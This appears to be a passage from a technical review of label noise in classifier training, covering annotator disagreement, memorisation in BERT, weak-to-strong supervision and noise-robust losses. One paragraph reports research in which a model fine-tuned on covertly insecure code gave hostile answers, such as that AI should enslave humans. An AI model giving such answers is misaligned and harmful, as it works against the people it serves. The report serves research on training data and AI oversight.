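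Such items seem to exist. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2010), in *Some Empirical Evidence for Annotation Noise in a Benchmarked Dataset*, collected 20 crowd labels for each of 800 items from a textual entailment benchmark, a two-class forerunner of NLI. They split the labels into two sets of ten per item. A model with three kinds of item fitted the votes, but a model with two kinds did not, even when it allowed for annotators of different skill. Workers chose "entailed" 20% of the time on 343 items, 89% of the time on 298, and 55% of the time on the remaining 159, a fifth of the total. The same three-kind model also fitted the other set of labels. A dataset with one label per item would contain nearly random labels for those 159 items, whether the workers were guessing or were divided between two defensible readings.

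The damage that coin tosses can do depends on where the hard cases lie. Beigman and Beigman Klebanov constructed a worst case for a linear classifier, which separates the classes with a straight boundary. The hard cases form a band on the positive side, with a few easy positive items between the band and the true boundary. If 1,500 of 10,000 training items are hard, coin tosses should give them about equal numbers of each label, but an excess of 2 × √1,500, or about 77, negative labels is only two standard deviations from the average. With that excess and fewer than 77 easy items in the gap, the classifier can reduce its total disagreements with the training labels by moving the boundary to the far side of the band. It then gets all the easy items in the gap wrong, which is up to about 0.9% of the 8,500 easy items.

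The paper therefore concludes that a hard case bias of about 1% cannot be ruled out with 95% confidence for a dataset of that size. The excess grows only with the square root of the number of items, so the possible bias falls as 1/√N. With a million items and the same share of hard cases, it would be about 0.1%.

That holds for a learner that minimises the 0-1 loss. The voted perceptron, which was popular in language processing at the time, behaves differently. It goes through the examples one by one and shifts its boundary whenever it gets one wrong. All the boundaries it has had then vote on each new item. Beigman and Beigman Klebanov placed the hard cases far out on the positive side and simplified the updates so that the boundary only slides back and forth, each time to about the position of the item it misclassified.

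With 15% hard cases, 7.5% of the training examples are hard cases labelled "negative", and any of these can drag the boundary far from its proper place. It returns only when the learner meets an easy item close to the true boundary. If a strip next to that boundary holds slightly less than 7.5% of all items, the boundary spends most of its time beyond the strip, and the vote goes against every easy item inside. That amounts to nearly 9% of the easy items, and the share does not fall as the dataset grows. (The published proof has the boundary beyond a strip of exactly 7.5% for two thirds of the time. Its transition probabilities actually give one half, but a slightly narrower strip restores the majority and the conclusion.)

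The proof does not cover cross-entropy training, but logistic regression has a similar weakness. The gradient of its loss is the error multiplied by the feature values, so a mislabelled item with extreme features has a large effect on the weights.

### A test with 20 annotators

*Difficult Cases* (Beigman Klebanov and Beigman, 2014) looked for hard case bias in real annotations. Twenty students read ten texts and marked each word, at its first appearance, as "old" if it was related in meaning to an earlier word and "new" if it was not. Agreement was low (kappa 0.45). A word was easy if at most two or at least 17 annotators called it old, and very hard if nine to eleven did. The classifier was a support vector machine, another linear method, with two features: how similarly two words are used in newspaper articles, and how closely they are connected in WordNet, a dictionary-like database.

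Average accuracy over 25 random splits into training and test data was as follows:

| Training data | Easy test words | Hard test words |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.781 | 0.643 |
| Easy and hard | 0.764 | 0.654 |
| Easy, hard and very hard | 0.761 | 0.650 |
| Hard | 0.620 | 0.626 |

Adding hard words to the training data lowered accuracy on the easy ones by 1.7 percentage points. When trained on hard words alone, the classifier learned almost nothing, and in 24 of the 25 runs it labeled every word as new. Training on easy words worked better than training on hard ones, even when the test words were hard.

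The loss is statistically significant by the paper's test, but that test overstates the certainty. It assumes the 25 splits are independent, although they reuse the same words. Including the hard words in training also raised accuracy on the hard test words by 1.1 points, so whether they belong in the training data depends partly on what the classifier is for.

The hard words did harm by making the classifier rely less on WordNet. WordNet connects "deck", as in observation deck, with "buy", because a deck can be a packet of illegal drugs and to buy someone can mean to bribe them. Annotators mostly called "deck" new. After training on such cases, the classifier also missed good connections that only WordNet supplied, such as "stall" with "market" and "partner" with "wife". It found 42% of the old words among the easy ones, down from 53%, although it made fewer false connections. The same hard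 words might have done no harm if the classifier had had features that could tell an apt rare meaning from an absurd one. The harm did not come about in the way the theory describes. The hard words lay both near the boundary and far from it, and most of their labels were informative, with average majorities of 66% and 71%. Adding the very hard words, whose labels really were random, made no significant difference.

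### Habits that a model can learn

Annotators' errors can also be habitual. In *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (2008), Reidsma and Carletta simulated this with artificial data, for which they knew every true label. They generated 3,000 items with one feature and five possible labels, corrupted the labels to varying degrees, trained a small neural network on 2,000 items and tested it on the other 1,000. They scored each network against both the corrupted and the true test labels.

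When the simulated annotators made random errors, the network mostly did not reproduce them, and its true accuracy was higher than its measured accuracy. When the annotators overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too. If they overused it enough, measured accuracy was higher than true accuracy, because the network's predictions and the test labels contained the same mistakes.

How strong the habit had to be to inflate scores depended on how well the feature predicted the label. When the feature was a very strong predictor, scores were inflated only once kappa fell below about 0.55. When it was a weak predictor, scores could be inflated even with a kappa above 0.8, which many researchers took as a guarantee of quality.

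Weak connections are vulnerable because it takes less noise to change the most likely label. Suppose annotators replace 15% of all other labels with a favourite label. If an item's most likely class has a true probability of 0.30 and the favourite has 0.17, the recorded probabilities are 0.30 × 0.85 = 0.26 and 0.17 + 0.15 × 0.83 = 0.29, so the favourite becomes the most likely label. If the true probabilities are 0.90 and 0.025, annotators would have to replace about 47% of the other labels for this to happen.

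Reidsma and Carletta give the example of "Yeah" in conversation, which can signal agreement or mere attention. An annotator may habitually label it one way. They suggest testing whether two annotators' labels are correlated on the items where they disagree. A correlation points to a pattern that a model could learn, but the lack of one does not rule out such a pattern.

### Noise that costs nothing

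Ahfock and McLachlan (2021), in *Harmless label noise and informative soft-labels in supervised classification*, prove that a large number of wrong labels can be harmless when the available information does not determine the class. Suppose that 70% of reviews with a certain text come from people who liked the film, and that an annotator labels such reviews "positive" with a probability of 70%. The annotator's label is then wrong 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of the time. Yet the annotator's labels and the true ones have the same distribution for every text, so a model trained on either will be equally accurate on average. In a simulated dataset of 500 items, 24% of the labels were wrong without any loss of information.

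Random flips at the same rate would require nearly four times as much data, because they add randomness to the true labels. These annotators' labels add none, since each is drawn from the same distribution as the item's true label. In that simulation, even the best possible classifier would get about 16% of the true labels wrong. In Zhu and colleagues' terms, the relative signal strength is 1 on every item.

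Several such annotators can even be better than the truth, since their votes reveal the probability while a true label reveals only one outcome. Ahfock and McLachlan derive the advantage for m annotators whose probabilities are only roughly right:

m(1 + α) / (m + α)

where α is larger the closer the annotators' probabilities are to the true ones. With five annotators and α = 10, the result is 3.7. A model trained on the true labels then has 3.7 times as much avoidable error as one trained on the votes, once the dataset is large. For seven clinicians who judged 76 colonoscopy videos, they estimated α at a little over 5.

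The proof for groups assumes that a logistic regression describes the task correctly, that annotators' errors on different items are independent, and that their votes match the true probabilities on average. Ahfock and McLachlan acknowledge that the formula never gives a value below 1, so it cannot represent annotators whose labels are less useful than the truth. They also cite earlier work in which class-dependent noise at fixed rates kept logistic regression from finding the right weights, however much data it had.

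The assumption about the votes suits a task such as predicting a reviewer's star rating from an ambivalent text, but not the sentence about the twelve jurors who did not fail to vote against acquittal. That sentence determines the answer, so the true probability of "entailment" is zero, and any votes for it are added noise. Calling both kinds of item "difficult" obscures this difference, and the proof depends on it.

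Gu and colleagues found that noise harms performance more on easier tasks, which fits this account. They trained a pool of image models on correctly labelled pictures and used those models' predictions as noisy labels for training others. As noise increased, accuracy fell faster for telling cats from dogs (97.8% with clean labels) than for detecting cancer in tissue scans (87.7% with clean labels). Those two tasks used different networks, but the same trend appeared with a single network on three 20-class tasks of increasing difficulty. Gu and colleagues suggest that when classes already overlap, mislabelling some items makes little difference. For example, random flips at 20% raise the variance of the label from 0.01 to 0.16 if the true probability of a class is 0.99, but only from 0.21 to 0.24 if it is 0.70. Accuracy also has further to fall on easy tasks because it starts higher.

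Another finding by Gu and colleagues seems to contradict Ahfock and McLachlan. At the same noise rate, errors concentrated on difficult images did more harm than random ones in both two-class tasks. Gu and colleagues attribute this to the loss of information near the boundary between the classes, which is where Ahfock and McLachlan's harmless errors fall. In a task with 100 classes, errors on difficult images did less harm than random ones. The labelling models in that task mostly confused similar categories, such as one mammal with another.

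A likely reason is how the labels were produced. Ahfock and McLachlan's annotators choose each label in proportion to its true probability, so the majority on every item still tends to be right. Gu and colleagues' labelling models always gave their most likely answer, and models that share a weakness will make the same mistake on the same images. People can share mistakes too. If 40 of 100 annotators misread the sentence about the jurors, a model needs more examples of that kind to learn the right answer, but if 60 misread it, more examples will teach the model the wrong one.

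## What pretrained language models learn from wrong labels

A large neural network can fit every label in its training set, including the wrong ones. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained ordinary image networks on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes, after replacing every label with a random one. One network with 1.6 million weights reached 100% accuracy on the random training labels and 9.8% on the test set, where guessing gives 10%. With the true labels, it also reached 100% in training, but 86% on the test set.

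Many researchers had thought that networks did well on test data because training could only produce fairly simple classifiers. As *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out, simple classifiers could not have fitted random labels. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted every label, and test accuracy declined steadily as the noise increased. The networks had therefore learned whatever signal remained as well as memorising the random labels.

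### Shared patterns first, errors later

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, found that networks learn simple patterns before they memorise noise. They trained 100 copies of a small network, each from different starting weights, for one pass through the data (an epoch). On real data, many examples were classified correctly by nearly every copy, and others by almost none. With random labels, the examples differed much less in how many copies classified them correctly. Real data evidently contain simple patterns that any copy finds quickly.

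The gradient explains much of this order. Early in training, the model's predictions are uncertain for every example, so correct and wrong examples produce gradients of similar size. The gradients from correct examples add up, because words like "superb" occur in thousands of positive reviews, while those from random errors mostly cancel out. Once the model fits the correct examples, their gradients shrink. In the earlier example of 100 positive reviews, the gradient from the one mislabelled review ended up as large as those from the other 99 combined. A logistic regression with six features cannot get past that balance, but a large network can fit all 100 labels by using details that only the mislabelled review contains, such as an unusual combination of names.

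Accuracy on correctly labelled test examples therefore tends to rise at first, then fall when the memorised details start to affect predictions on new texts. Early stopping ends training near the peak. *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?* (Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues, 2022) shows such a curve for BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, on a four-class news dataset with 40% random label errors.

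They located the peak with a validation set that also contained wrong labels. This works because random noise preserves the ranking of models, as in the two-class case. Here a model with a true accuracy of 90% would be expected to score about 55%, and one with a true accuracy of 80% about 51%.

Memorising errors does not always harm predictions on new items. *Reason to Rote* (2025) trained language models on addition problems, some with wrong answers, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143. After 4,000 steps, the models gave the correct sum for nearly all of the mislabelled training problems, although they had never seen those answers. They later memorised the wrong answers but remained almost perfect on new problems. Addition follows an exact rule, so memorising exceptions to it probably interferes less with other predictions than memorising exceptions to a vague category such as "positive review".

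A model that has memorised a wrong label can also retain traces of the correct one. *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?* (2024) used probes, small classifiers that predict a label from the output of each layer. On some tasks, including the sentiment dataset SST-2, a mislabelled example's original label was easier to predict from the earlier layers, and the wrong label became the easier one only in later layers. The layer where this switch occurred varied widely between tasks.

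### How BERT learns and forgets

Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021), in *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, followed BERT through fine-tuning on named entity recognition, which means marking words that name people, organisations, places and so on. They scrambled as many as half of the training labels and saw three phases. In the fitting phase, accuracy on training and validation data rises quickly. In the settling phase, both accuracies stay level and BERT gives the scrambled words their correct labels. In the memorisation phase, BERT learns the wrong labels one by one and its validation accuracy falls.

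During the settling phase, 30% noise lowered the validation score by only 0.9%. The phase was long, though shorter with more noise, so the exact stopping point mattered little. Pretraining seems to produce this phase, since the same network with random starting weights didn't have one and did worse overall. But pretraining on other kinds of data may not have this effect, because an image network pretrained on pictures began memorising errors at once.

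Tänzer and colleagues also measured forgetting, which occurs when a model classifies an example correctly after one epoch but not after the next. BERT forgot about 3% of the examples it had learned, compared with 78% for a bi-LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a sentence word by word in both directions. Because those two models differ in many ways, the fairer comparison is with BERT's own architecture without pretraining, which forgot about 10%.

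Pretraining text also contains noise, and a model that starts from random weights has no earlier training to limit the effect of that noise. In *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*, Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026) replaced some of the training sequences with random tokens. Training briefly on artificial sequences with a regular structure before pretraining reduced the damage. A model with a billion weights trained this way needed up to 49% less natural text to reach the same loss.

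### Why memorising can be necessary

BERT's resistance to isolated labelling errors also makes it slow to learn classes with few correct examples. When Tänzer and colleagues removed most sentences containing place names from the training data, BERT needed at least 25 such sentences to predict that class at all, and about 100 before its score levelled off. On a biomedical dataset, it needed almost 50 examples to start predicting the rare class.

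The computer scientist Vitaly Feldman turned this tension into a theorem in a 2020 paper, *Does Learning Require Memorization?* Feldman measures how far a learner has memorised a training example as

P(model predicts its label | example in training set) − P(model predicts its label | example left out)

A value near 1 means that the model gets the label only by having seen that very example. The argument for why this can be necessary runs as follows:

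1. Real data consist of many kinds of item, and a large share of them are rare. A film review written as a mock recipe is one such kind.
2. A training set therefore contains many examples that are the only one of their kind.
3. No other example indicates the right label for that kind, so a learner that does not fit the lone example will often be wrong about it.
4. Each rare kind hardly matters by itself, but together they make up a substantial share of future items.

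The learner's extra error is at least the number of lone examples it fails to fit, multiplied by the average share of future items in each such kind. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 training reviews are the only ones of their kind, and each of those kinds makes up one in 10,000 future reviews on average. A learner that misclassifies 400 of the 1,000 then gets at least 4% more of all future reviews wrong than it needed to.

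This learner cannot distinguish a mislabelled example from a correctly labelled rare one, since other examples support neither label. If 10% of the lone examples are mislabelled, memorising all of them gives the right answer for 90% of the rare kinds and the wrong one for the rest. That usually helps overall, but the same ability that lets the learner handle rare cases also makes it memorise wrong labels.

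The theorem depends on the first premise. If rare kinds made up only a tiny share of future items, or if a rare item resembled common ones closely enough to reveal its label, a learner could ignore lone examples with little loss of accuracy. Pretraining probably helps a model infer a rare item's label from its resemblance to common ones. A model pretrained on a great deal of text may recognise a mock recipe as sarcasm even if the labelled data contain only one.

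### Random errors and real ones

The 0.9% loss came from scrambled labels, which can't be predicted from the text. When Zhu and colleagues mislabeled 70% of the 108,000 training examples in the news collection, BERT's test accuracy fell by only about 10%. This is not very surprising, because with four classes, 70% random noise leaves the correct label on 30% of the examples in each class and each wrong label on about 23%, so the correct label is still the most common.

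They then used news headlines in Hausa and Yorùbá that a program had labelled from word lists. For example, the program labelled a text "Africa" if it contained the name of an African country or capital. Half of the Hausa labels were wrong, and accuracy was up to 35% lower than with correct labels. A program that follows a rule makes the same mistake on every similar text, and BERT can learn the rule.

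The comparison probably exaggerates the difference between the two kinds of noise, because the Hausa set has only 2,045 training examples. BERT's losses when training stopped are better evidence. With random errors, the wrong labels had clearly higher losses than the correct ones. The losses overlapped much more with the word-list labels, so BERT had been learning the wrong and correct ones at similar rates.

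In *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, Chong, Hong and Manning (2022) kept the texts and the model the same and varied only the errors. The task was to label each word in 1,827 tweets with its part of speech. Experts had labelled the tweets, and crowd workers had later relabelled them. The researchers replaced up to 20% of the expert labels in one of three ways: at random, according to the word's true class, or with crowd workers' labels that differed from the experts'. Accuracy against the expert labels stayed high with the first two kinds of error but fell steadily as more of the crowd workers' errors were added.

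When the crowd's majority labels replaced all the experts' labels, 79.5% of the new labels were correct by the experts' standard. A model trained on them agreed with the experts on 82.0% of the test words, so it was barely more accurate than its training data. It had learned the crowd's habits and agreed with the crowd on 89.3% of the test words, much as the small network in Reidsma and Carletta's simulation learned the habits in its training labels.

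One large benchmark complicates the picture. Wu, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *NoisywikiHow*, collected 89,143 steps from how-to articles, such as "Check calories on food packaging", which a model must assign to one of 158 goals, such as losing weight. To imitate human confusion, they kept the label and replaced the step with the most similar one they could find under another goal. With correct labels, the language model BART chose the right goal 61.7% of the time. With errors, its peak accuracy was:

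| Wrong labels | Confusable steps | Random errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60.3% | 59.8% |
| 20% | 58.9% | 58.9% |
| 40% | 54.6% | 55.7% |
| 60% | 49.8% | 51.5% |

The realistic errors did slightly more harm than random ones only at high rates. After accuracy peaked, further training reduced it more slowly with realistic errors than with random ones. Memorising that a step about lightening skin belongs under "Coloring Hair" probably does little damage elsewhere, whereas a random error attaches a label to something unrelated. Wu and colleagues call the realistic errors real-world noise, but a program produced them, choosing each replacement separately, so they may lack the consistent patterns of error that did the damage in the tweets.

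Accuracy also depends on which goals have the wrong labels. At 10% noise, accuracy fell to 58.0% when the errors were confined to the rarest goals and to 60.3% when they were spread over all goals. The size of the loss suggests that the 10% refers to the whole training set. If so, more than half of the examples for the rarest goals were mislabeled.

Automatic labelling can also make the wrong label the most common one. *Analysing the Noise Model Error for Realistic Noisy Label Data* (Hedderich, Zhu and Klakow, 2021) introduced NoisyNER, a set of Estonian texts in which a program marked names by looking them up in lists. The program made mistakes because the lists were incomplete, Estonian words change their endings, and some names are ambiguous (Tartu is both a city and a personal name). Across the seven versions of the labels, it found between 18% and 49% of the true names. In several versions,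 it gave some kinds of name a particular wrong label at least as often as the right one, a problem that more data of the same sort cannot fix.

NoiseBench, a 2024 benchmark by Elena Merdjanovska and colleagues, covers the same task with real errors made by experts, crowd workers, automatic methods and language models. They found that models handle these real errors considerably worse than simulated ones. So pretrained models resist scattered wrong labels, provided there are enough examples and the correct label remains the most common. The evidence gives much less reason to expect them to resist a mistake that annotators or programs make repeatedly.

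### Wrong labels compared with bad spelling

Most of these experiments used models with a few hundred million weights at most. Li and Sen (2026), in *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, tested three generative models, the largest with 7 billion weights, though all three date from between 2019 and 2024. They corrupted 20, 30 or 40% of the training examples in one of three ways: a wrong label, spelling mistakes in the input, or grammatical mistakes in the input. For two-class sentiment classification, wrong labels had these effects on test accuracy:

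| Model | Correct labels | 20% wrong | 30% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million weights) | 91.3% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 75.5% |
| Qwen2 (0.5 billion) | 94.4% | 90.7% | 81.6% | 57.7% |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 94.1% | 91.6% | 95.1% | 85.1% |

Spelling and grammatical mistakes changed accuracy on this task by less than half a percentage point. Wrong labels were also the most harmful on the other two tasks, question answering and translation, but the three kinds of noise differed in severity. The spelling mistakes changed one character in about a tenth of the words, which leaves a review easy to read. The wrong labels in question answering were random answers taken from other questions, which removes all the useful information.

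Some of the results are also erratic. Llama-2 did better with 30% wrong labels than with none, and its question-answering score fell from 85.7 to 52.2 at 30% noise but only to 73.9 at 40%. Chance may therefore have had a large effect on individual figures in the table.

Li and Sen also compared each model's internals with those of a copy fine-tuned on clean data. The early layers were nearly identical. The later layers, which contain most of the information about the task, generally differed most, and wrong labels changed them more than bad spelling or grammar did. Attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on the others, changed little. The two models differed internally even on test items they answered the same way, so noise can affect a model without changing its predictions. But fine-tuning may change the later layers most whatever the data, so the larger differences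 there may not be specific to noise.

### Labels written by language models

Developers who use a language model to label data need to know how many of its mistakes they can tolerate. Khan and Misri (2026) studied this in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, using a classifier with 395 million weights that routes messages, for instance by choosing which department should handle a complaint. A model with 27 billion weights wrote 2,818 training messages to fit given answers. It then labelled each message without seeing the intended answer, and the dataset's developers kept only the messages whose label matched that answer.

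With these labels, the classifier was right on 86.9% of 1,065 test messages. Random errors in 10% of the training labels had no detectable effect, although a drop of up to 1.7 percentage points is possible. Accuracy fell by 3.4 points with 20% random errors and by 8.7 with 40%. Khan and Misri then replaced 20% of the labels with the wrong option that models trained on clean labels scored highest for each message. Accuracy fell by 7.4 points, more than twice the drop from random errors at the same rate. They estimate that the full set was as useful as about 1,100 correctly labelled messages when it had 20% random errors, but only about 455 when it had 20% of these high-scoring errors.

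They also trained a simple classifier on counts of words and character sequences, which tests what pretraining contributes. With clean labels, it was almost as accurate as the pretrained model, at 85.9%. With 20% random errors, its accuracy fell by 6.9 points, about twice the pretrained model's loss. With the tempting errors, the simple classifier lost 10.1 points and the pretrained model lost 7.4, so pretraining gave less protection against errors with a pattern.

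Labels from a language model of another family differed from the existing labels on 3.5% of the test messages, which gives an estimate of the real error rate. If the training labels have the same error rate, the loss in accuracy is between 0.1 points for random errors and 1.3 points for tempting ones. About half of the disagreements on multiple-choice questions involved the tempting option, so real errors seem to fall between random and tempting ones.

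These figures come from one training run at each noise level. They also can't show a mistake that both language models make. The same model wrote the training and test messages, so a classifier that copied its mistakes would score higher.

### When a student surpasses its teacher

The annotating model in that study was much larger than the classifier. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tried the reverse in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They trained a small model on true labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a larger model on the results. Their measure of success is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

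(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (student's accuracy with true labels − teacher's accuracy)

If a teacher model is right 70% of the time and a student model would reach 90% with true labels, a student that reaches 80% with the teacher's labels has recovered half the gap. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when trained on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2. In predicting which of two chat responses people prefer, students usually recovered only about a tenth.

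A student model can surpass its teacher for the same reason that BERT can be more accurate than the scrambled labels it was trained on. If pretraining has already given the student a good representation of the task, it can quickly learn the pattern in the teacher's correct labels, which the mistakes don't fit. The advantage disappears if the student can also predict the mistakes, or if it trains long enough to memorise them.

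Moses Charikar and colleagues made part of this precise in 2024, for tasks in which the answer is a number and the error is the average squared difference:

student's error ≤ teacher's error − average squared difference between student and teacher

If the teacher's error is 0.20 and the student differs from it by 0.05, the student's error is at most 0.15, while a student that copies its teacher exactly does no better than the teacher. The proof assumes that the student has enough data, that the true answer is among the functions it can choose from, and that it can also choose any weighted average of two of those functions. Without such conditions, a student might differ from its teacher because it is worse.

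Shashwat Goel and colleagues (2025) later found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that student models gained more from weaker teacher models whose mistakes were less like their own. They also found that models' mistakes are becoming more alike as the models improve, which would make such gains harder to get.

### Wrong answers that change behaviour elsewhere

Consistently wrong answers can also affect how a model behaves on unrelated tasks. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with code that contained undisclosed security flaws. On selected questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans, while the original model did not. An extended version in *Nature* in 2026 reports rates of up to 50% in some models, and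 other researchers in 2025 obtained similar results with bad medical and financial advice. The effect largely vanished when the requests asked for insecure code for a security class, so the flawed code alone does not explain it. Random errors would be expected only to make the model less accurate or less confident at programming, because they pull the weights in different directions. Thousands of answers that covertly harm the user pull the weights in the same direction, and a general tendency to give harmful answers fits these examples as well as a narrow tendency to write bad code.

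## Training methods for noisy labels

Early stopping limits how many wrong labels a model memorises, but it can't undo mistakes that the model learns along with the correct patterns. Researchers have therefore tried changing the loss, the labels or the choice of training examples. Each of these methods relies on an assumption about how wrong labels differ from correct ones, and most fail when that assumption is false.

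### Correcting the loss with a transition matrix

If a developer knows how often annotators mislabel each class as each other class, the training program can account for those errors. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016) describes two ways to do this. We can illustrate both with the earlier matrix, in which annotators record 10% of positive reviews as negative and 30% of negative reviews as positive, and a model that gives a review probabilities of 0.7 for positive and 0.3 for negative.

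Forward correction turns this prediction about the true class into a prediction about the recorded label:

P(recorded "positive") = 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.72

P(recorded "negative") = 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.28

The program then applies cross-entropy to these numbers, so the loss is 0.33 if the annotator recorded "positive" and 1.27 if the annotator recorded "negative". After training, the developer uses the model's own prediction of 0.7, without the matrix.

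Backward correction leaves the prediction alone. It takes the ordinary losses for the two labels, 0.357 and 1.204, and combines them with weights from the inverse of the matrix:

loss if recorded "positive" = 1.167 × 0.357 − 0.167 × 1.204 = 0.22

loss if recorded "negative" = −0.5 × 0.357 + 1.5 × 1.204 = 1.63

These weights make the loss correct on average. Annotators record 90% of positive reviews as positive and 10% as negative, so the average loss is 0.9 × 0.22 + 0.1 × 1.63 = 0.36, which equals the loss with the correct label.

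With the true matrix, unlimited data and a flexible enough network, both corrections lead to the same model as training on correct labels. In practice, forward correction usually did better. Patrini and colleagues suspect numerical problems with the inverse, or a change in the shape of the loss that makes it harder to minimise. The minus signs in the backward loss may also contribute. If the model gives a probability of 0.99 to a recorded "positive", the backward loss is −0.76, and it falls without limit as the probability approaches 1, so a network that can memorise every label can keep lowering its loss.

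With forward correction, a model can still lower its training loss by memorising wrong labels. If 20% of labels in a two-class task are flipped at random, a model that predicts every true label with certainty has an average corrected loss of 0.50, while one that has memorised the recorded labels has a loss of 0.22. *Label Noise: Correcting the Forward-Correction* (2023) proposes a lower bound on the training loss, because noisy labels imply a minimum that a model can only go below by overfitting.

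Developers rarely know the matrix. They can have experts relabel a sample, or they can estimate the matrix from the noisy labels alone. Patrini and colleagues do the second by training an ordinary network on the noisy labels and finding the review it rates most likely to be positive. If that review is certainly positive, the network's probabilities for it, say 0.90 for positive and 0.10 for negative, form the first row of the matrix. The review rated most likely to be negative supplies the second row. Errors in these probabilities carry over to the matrix. A network that has begun to memorise the noisy labels gives probabilities too close to 0 or 1, which makes the labels look cleaner than they are. On CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes and few examples of each, a network trained on heavily noisy labels without correction reached 17.1% accuracy. Forward correction raised this to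 68.4% with the true matrix but lowered it to 15.9% with the estimated one.

Estimation worked better on the Stanford film reviews. Patrini and colleagues mislabelled 40% of one class and 5% of the other, then trained a one-directional LSTM. Its accuracy was 71.4% without correction, 84.7% with the true matrix and 84.2% with the estimated one, against 87.8% without any added errors. Such uneven noise shifts the boundary between the classes. An uncorrected model that fits the noisy labels perfectly assigns a review to the more heavily mislabelled class only if the true probability of that class exceeds 82%, rather than the usual 50%. When Patrini and colleagues instead flipped 10% of all labels at random, correction made almost no difference (85.0% with the true matrix, 85.2% without), as expected, because such noise leaves the best classifier unchanged. A single matrix also can't represent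 noise that depends on the individual item.

### Losses that tolerate random noise

Some losses need no matrix. Mean absolute error, which for classification amounts to

loss = 1 − p(recorded label)

never exceeds 1, whereas cross-entropy has no upper limit. For an item with k possible labels, the k losses always add up to k − 1, whatever the model predicts. If labels are wrong at random at a rate of η, the expected loss is therefore

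η + (1 − ηk/(k − 1)) × loss on the correct label

For two classes, this has the same form as Angluin and Laird's formula for disagreements. As long as η is below (k − 1)/k, the model with the lowest expected loss on noisy labels also has the lowest expected loss on correct ones. *Asymmetric Loss Functions for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) gives the general condition that the losses over all possible labels add up to a constant. Cross-entropy doesn't meet this condition, because the two losses add up to 1.56 for a prediction of (0.7, 0.3) and to 4.6 for (0.99, 0.01).

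The price is slow learning, as the size of the gradients shows. Before a network outputs probabilities, it computes a raw score for each class, called a logit. The slope of the loss with respect to the logit of the recorded class is 1 − p for cross-entropy and p(1 − p) for mean absolute error, ignoring the sign. Generalised cross-entropy, which Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, introduced as a compromise, is

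loss = (1 − p^q) / q

with a slope of p^q (1 − p). As *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) notes, it becomes mean absolute error when q is 1 and approaches cross-entropy as q approaches 0.

| Probability of the recorded label | Cross-entropy | Generalised, q = 0.5 | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.099 | 0.0099 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
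| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.0099 |

When the model gives the recorded label a probability of only 0.01, mean absolute error produces a hundredth of the slope that cross-entropy does. This helps if the label is wrong, but it also slows learning from correct labels that the model has yet to learn. In a task with 100 classes, nearly every example starts at about 0.01. *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), which showed that mean absolute error is robust to noisy labels, also warned that its vanishing gradients would slow training. Zhang and Sabuncu then found that it can perform poorly on difficult datasets. Their generalized cross-entropy loss has a parameter q, which gives cross-entropy as it approaches 0 and mean absolute error at 1. With q between 0 and 1, a model learns faster than with mean absolute error but gives up part of the robustness guarantee.

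Mean absolute error also encourages overconfident predictions on disputed items. If 60% of annotators call a review positive, the expected loss is 0.6 − 0.2p, where p is the predicted probability of "positive". This loss is lowest at p = 1, whereas expected cross-entropy is lowest at p = 0.6.

Results on text are mixed. In Patrini and colleagues' film-review experiment with lopsided noise, the "unhinged" loss, another loss with a constant sum, raised a simple network's accuracy from 58.1% to 72.9%. Without added errors, it lowered accuracy from 86.7% to 83.3%. With lopsided noise, the LSTM was much less accurate when trained with the unhinged loss (59.4%) than with cross-entropy (71.4%).

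Label smoothing keeps cross-entropy but shifts some of each label's probability to the other classes. With a smoothing factor of 0.1 and two classes, a recorded "positive" becomes a target of 0.95 for positive and 0.05 for negative. The model no longer gains by pushing its probabilities towards 1, which is what memorising a label requires. But the loss hardly changes when the model confidently contradicts a label. In the earlier example of the glowing review, it falls from 4.6 to 4.4. According to *A Gift from Label Smoothing* (2022), researchers first found that smoothing counteracts label noise and later that it can make predictions too uncertain when many labels are wrong. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) reports that smoothing had outperformed loss correction in some experiments, with little theory to explain why.

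### Selecting and relabelling examples

Networks learn shared patterns first, so examples with wrong labels tend to have the highest losses early in training. Small-loss selection therefore ranks the examples by loss after each epoch and trains only on, say, the 75% with the lowest losses. The developer has to choose the percentage, ideally using a rough estimate of the noise rate.

A two-component Gaussian mixture avoids that choice. The program fits two bell curves to the distribution of losses, one for the mostly correct labels and one for the mostly wrong ones. Suppose the first curve covers 80% of the examples, with a mean loss of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.3, and the second covers the other 20%, with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. An example with a loss of 1.0 has a probability of 0.87 of belonging to the first group, while for a loss of 1.5 the probability is 0.01.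 If the losses form a single hump, the program will still fit two curves, but they won't separate correct labels from wrong ones.

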